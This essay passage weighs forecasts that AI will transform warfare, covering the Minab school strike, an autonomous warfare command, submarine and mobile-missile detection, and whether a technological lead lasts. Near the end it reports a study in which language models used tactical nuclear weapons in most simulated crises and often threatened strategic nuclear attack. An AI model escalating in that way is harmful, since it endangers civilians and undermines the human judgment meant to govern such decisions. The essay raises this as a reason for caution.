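On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed at least 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. O'Connor cites reports of ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing procedures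 can make the same mistakes faster.

John Arquilla, who helped popularise the word "cyberwar" in 1993, worries about how little time people have to check each target. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, he calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each. That assumes officers consider one target at a time. If fifty teams worked in parallel, each could spend more than two hours on a target. But the US Air Force wants to reach 1,000 targets an hour, and at that rate fifty teams would have three minutes per target.

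### An Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper AI-driven ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress to create the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

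Hegseth named the project that is preparing the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in 1415. The longbow wasn't new, since the English had used it to win at Crécy 69 years earlier. And although it won the battle, Vincent points out that France eventually won the war, which makes Agincourt a poor example of a weapon deciding a war.

Hegseth's case for the command is better than his analogy. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that armed forces need a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars, and he is creating new career paths for people who operate robots. This is close to Krepinevich's view that a military revolution needs new organisation as well as new technology.

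Today's drones are less autonomous than the command's name suggests. Arquilla reports that Ukrainian operators often guide several drones towards the battle and identify targets, then let AI take over for the final attack. He expects swarms that need no operator, and thinks they will transform war. He may well be right that they will change how wars are fought. But drones are useful largely because armies can afford so many of them, which seems to conflict with his and Ronfeldt's 1993 prediction that mass would no longer decide wars.

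### Could AI find submarines?

Submarines are generally the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, so they matter most for second-strike capability. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even today's quietest nuclear submarines, and Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean". This would end deterrence only if a detectable signal traveled from the submarine to a sensor, the searcher had enough sensors in the right places, and the submarine's owner failed to respond.

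It is hard to detect anything deep underwater except by sound. O'Hanlon notes that some enthusiasts were already predicting transparent oceans in the 1990s, although hardly any light, radar or other electromagnetic radiation penetrates more than 100 to 200 metres of water. In clear ocean water, a laser loses roughly half its light every 25 metres. A pulse that travels 200 metres down and back passes through 400 metres of water, so it halves about 16 times, and at most about one part in 65,000 returns. From 400 metres down, about one part in four billion returns, even before allowing for light that scatters in the wrong direction. Better software can pick out a faint signal, but only from the light that returns.

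Sound travels much further. O'Hanlon, in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, expects sonar to improve gradually, mainly through better signal processing and more robotic sensors. One method uses low-frequency pulses and long lines of receivers placed away from the source. It might increase detection range tenfold in some conditions, and its advocates hope to find objects 100 kilometres away, although the published research is about fish. Submarines have also been getting quieter. The US Navy says it could once hear noisy submarines before they came close enough to attack, but now has to send out pulses to get the same warning.

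O'Hanlon's figures show that no single sensor is likely to see across an ocean, but a searcher may not need one. It could scatter large numbers of cheap robots and use AI to combine sounds too faint for any one of them to recognise. How many it would need depends very heavily on their range, because the area a sensor covers grows with the square of the distance at which it can detect something. Sam Winter-Levy, who has studied AI and nuclear deterrence, told Rodriguez that the search would cover tens of millions of square miles. This table assumes only 10 million, with enough overlap to leave no gaps:

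| Distance at which a sensor can detect a submarine | Sensors needed |
|---|---|
| 1 km | About 10 million |
| 10 km | About 100,000 |
| 100 km | About 1,000 |

At $100,000 each, 100,000 sensors would cost $10 billion, roughly the price of one new American missile submarine, so the idea is not absurd if each sensor can hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away. But the sensors would drift and run out of power. Ordinary radio doesn't work under water, so to report what they heard they would have to surface, send slow sound signals or connect to a cable. A searcher might do better to wait outside the enemy's ports and follow each submarine as it leaves.

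The submarine's owner would also notice 100,000 robots in the sea. It could destroy them, drown them out with noise, send out decoys that sound like submarines, or keep its submarines close to home, where its navy can protect them. O'Hanlon thinks that detecting a submarine's wake might work at long range, but that a submarine could counter this by turning often and going deeper. AI could also help with deception. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "fog of war machine" that would generate false signals. A 2025 RAND paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, treats the contest between hiding and finding as one of the main ones that AI could change.

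However, the side searching for submarines may adapt faster than the side hiding them, because software can improve in months, while a navy needs ten years or more to design and build a quieter submarine. The navy could use decoys and new patrol routes sooner, but it would have to know that its submarines had become easier to find.

To attack safely, a country would have to find and destroy every submarine. If its enemy has eight at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all eight is 66%. At 99% each, it is 92%. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but one wrong assumption by the attacker could leave all eight intact. Brodie's argument requires only that the attacker fear a good chance of retaliation, and in most of these cases the attacker still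 would.

Even an imperfect ability to find submarines could be dangerous. A government that feared losing its submarines might decide to fire its missiles at the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm much more serious.

### Mobile missiles and missile defence

Missiles on trucks are easier to find than submarines because light and radar work well in air, so they rely on moving and hiding for protection. O'Hanlon estimates that the curve of the Earth limits a radar's view to about 90 times the square root of its altitude, with both distances in miles. A satellite 400 miles up can therefore see 1,800 miles in each direction, but it moves so fast that any one launcher stays in view for less than 15 minutes. Watching continuously takes many satellites, which are much cheaper than they used to be, and AI can search their images for launchers. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani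 on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* accepts that AI could plausibly help find these missiles.

The record of hunting for mobile missile launchers is less encouraging. In the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as his model, the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. In the 2026 war with Iran, the Americans had Maven and far better sensors. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, credited AI with reducing Iran's ability to strike back, but Iran kept firing missiles. A large reduction is a success against conventional missiles, but if the missiles were nuclear, those that got through could still destroy several cities.

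The same problem affects missile defence. Aschenbrenner points out that Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of the 300 missiles that Iran launched in one attack. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through would still have been a disaster.

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to destroy almost all of an enemy's silos, mobile launchers and submarines at once. The limits of present weapons can't rule this out, because the claim is about weapons that nobody has invented. But on its first attempt, the attacker would have to trust a combination of new systems that it had never been able to test against a real enemy.

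### Is a few years' lead enough?

If AI makes military technology advance ten times as fast as it did in the twentieth century, a lead of two or three years would equal a lead of 20 to 30 years at the old pace. Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition had about that lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. A three-month lead would equal 20 years only if progress were 80 times as fast.

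The Gulf War supports this less well than Aschenbrenner suggests. In Biddle's simulations, the same technology did much worse against a more competent enemy. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition wanted only to drive its army out of Kuwait. The United States lost to the Taliban despite having at least as great a technological advantage. Aschenbrenner could reply that a large enough lead would overcome any amount of skill, as a modern tank army would overcome cavalry.

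A lead in research also takes time to become a lead in weapons. The coalition's troops already had their tanks, aircraft and thermal sights, and had trained with them. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years: four for research and design, three for testing, and three for building factories and training crews. If AI made the research and design a hundred times as fast and the other steps twice as fast, the weapon would still take about three years. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up manufacturing too, but admits that many obstacles could slow progress. Cyberweapons would have the fewest delays, because they need no factory.

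Aschenbrenner says that superintelligence will create a situation unseen since the start of the atomic era, so the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is another useful comparison. The Soviet Union still took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during those years. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, so a country with superintelligence might have a much larger advantage. But American leaders also did not want another world war, and a lead in AI would not remove that kind of reluctance.

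### Reasons to use the earlier record

A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is to be true. If AI belongs in the same class as the bomber and the computer virus, we should be sceptical of promises of quick victory but expect AI to change how armies fight.

Opponents have always looked for countermeasures, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to do so again, through sabotage. A superintelligence might counter each one faster than people could think of new ones, but this would help much less against a rival with similar AI. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that China could outbuild the United States in electricity and steal its algorithms. He concludes that American laboratories need much better security, but his argument is also a reason to doubt that any lead would last.

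Armed forces have also usually been slow to adopt new technology. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They are writing about society in general, but the distinction applies well to war, where an officer can check whether a bomb hit a building but may take years to find out whether hitting it helped.

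The Pentagon provides some examples of this slowness. In 2019 it began trying to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services, but an official audit in April 2025, cited by CSIS, found that it still had no framework to guide the work. In 2026 it told its contractors to stop using Claude in military work, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official said switching to other models on classified networks was not easy. But adoption can be quick. Palantir says the number of Maven users doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS estimates it has reached about 80,000. Wars speed up adoption, as the war in Ukraine did with drones.

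In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the Stuxnet researcher Jon Lindsay gave a more general reason for caution. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgment about what to aim for become more valuable, because prediction needs both. Both are scarce in war, since enemies hide and deceive, and governments often disagree about their goals. The strike on the school in Minab fits their point about data, and the exhausted target list fits the one about judgment.

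AI has improved a great deal since 2022 and may come to supply some of the judgment, but the early evidence is worrying. Arquilla describes a study in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated crises with three recent language models. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models may behave differently in a game, where nobody will die, than in a real crisis, and people have also used nuclear weapons in war games. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that better prediction leads to better decisions.

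Many of the forecasters also have something to gain. Palantir sells Maven. Hegseth has appointed Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell military technology, to help lead a project on the future of war. Lawfare notes that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, *Superintelligence Strategy* is by Hendrycks, who directs the centre, which works on AI risk; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was chief executive of Scale AI. These interests suggest that the forecasts are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, though forecasters with a stake have sometimes been right.

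### Reasons to think AI is different

Most older forecasts were about one weapon at a time, whereas AI could improve many at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". This argument deserves to be taken seriously, since O'Hanlon missed the rise of drones partly because he examined each technology separately. In 2018 he thought computers, robotics and AI might make 2020–2040 more revolutionary than the previous twenty years.

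If AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, then that revolution may be a better comparison than the tank. Industrial states conquered much of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century, often with very small armies. But they were decades ahead in technology, and they could still lose to opponents who bought modern rifles, as Italy did to Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened the Aztecs, so technology explains only part of that victory.

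Forecasts about information technology have also scored better than those about vehicles and weapons, and AI is information technology. This is a good reason to take predictions of AI's capabilities seriously. It is much weaker support for predictions about who will win wars, which those studies didn't grade. Aschenbrenner's own record so far shows the same pattern. His dated predictions are more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

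Nuclear weapons show that a new technology can sometimes live up to very large claims. Nobody relying on the record of earlier weapons in 1940 would have predicted Hiroshima. The bomb was an exception because it increased destructive power so much. AI has made some steps in targeting about ten times as fast, a large gain but far smaller than the bomb's. A future AI-designed weapon might come closer, but nine countries can now threaten nuclear retaliation, an obstacle the atomic bomb did not face in 1945.

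AI has been improving faster than many forecasters expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened the group's timelines. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, evidence from Maven and today's drones will soon be out of date, because those systems depend on much weaker AI. But these forecasts are about AI's capabilities, and a short timeline also leaves armed forces less time to reorganise around them.

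If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, then in the next few years complicated new weapons should start going from first design to mass use in months. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, submarines, aircraft and the organisations that run them will keep changing slowly over that period, even as AI gets much better.
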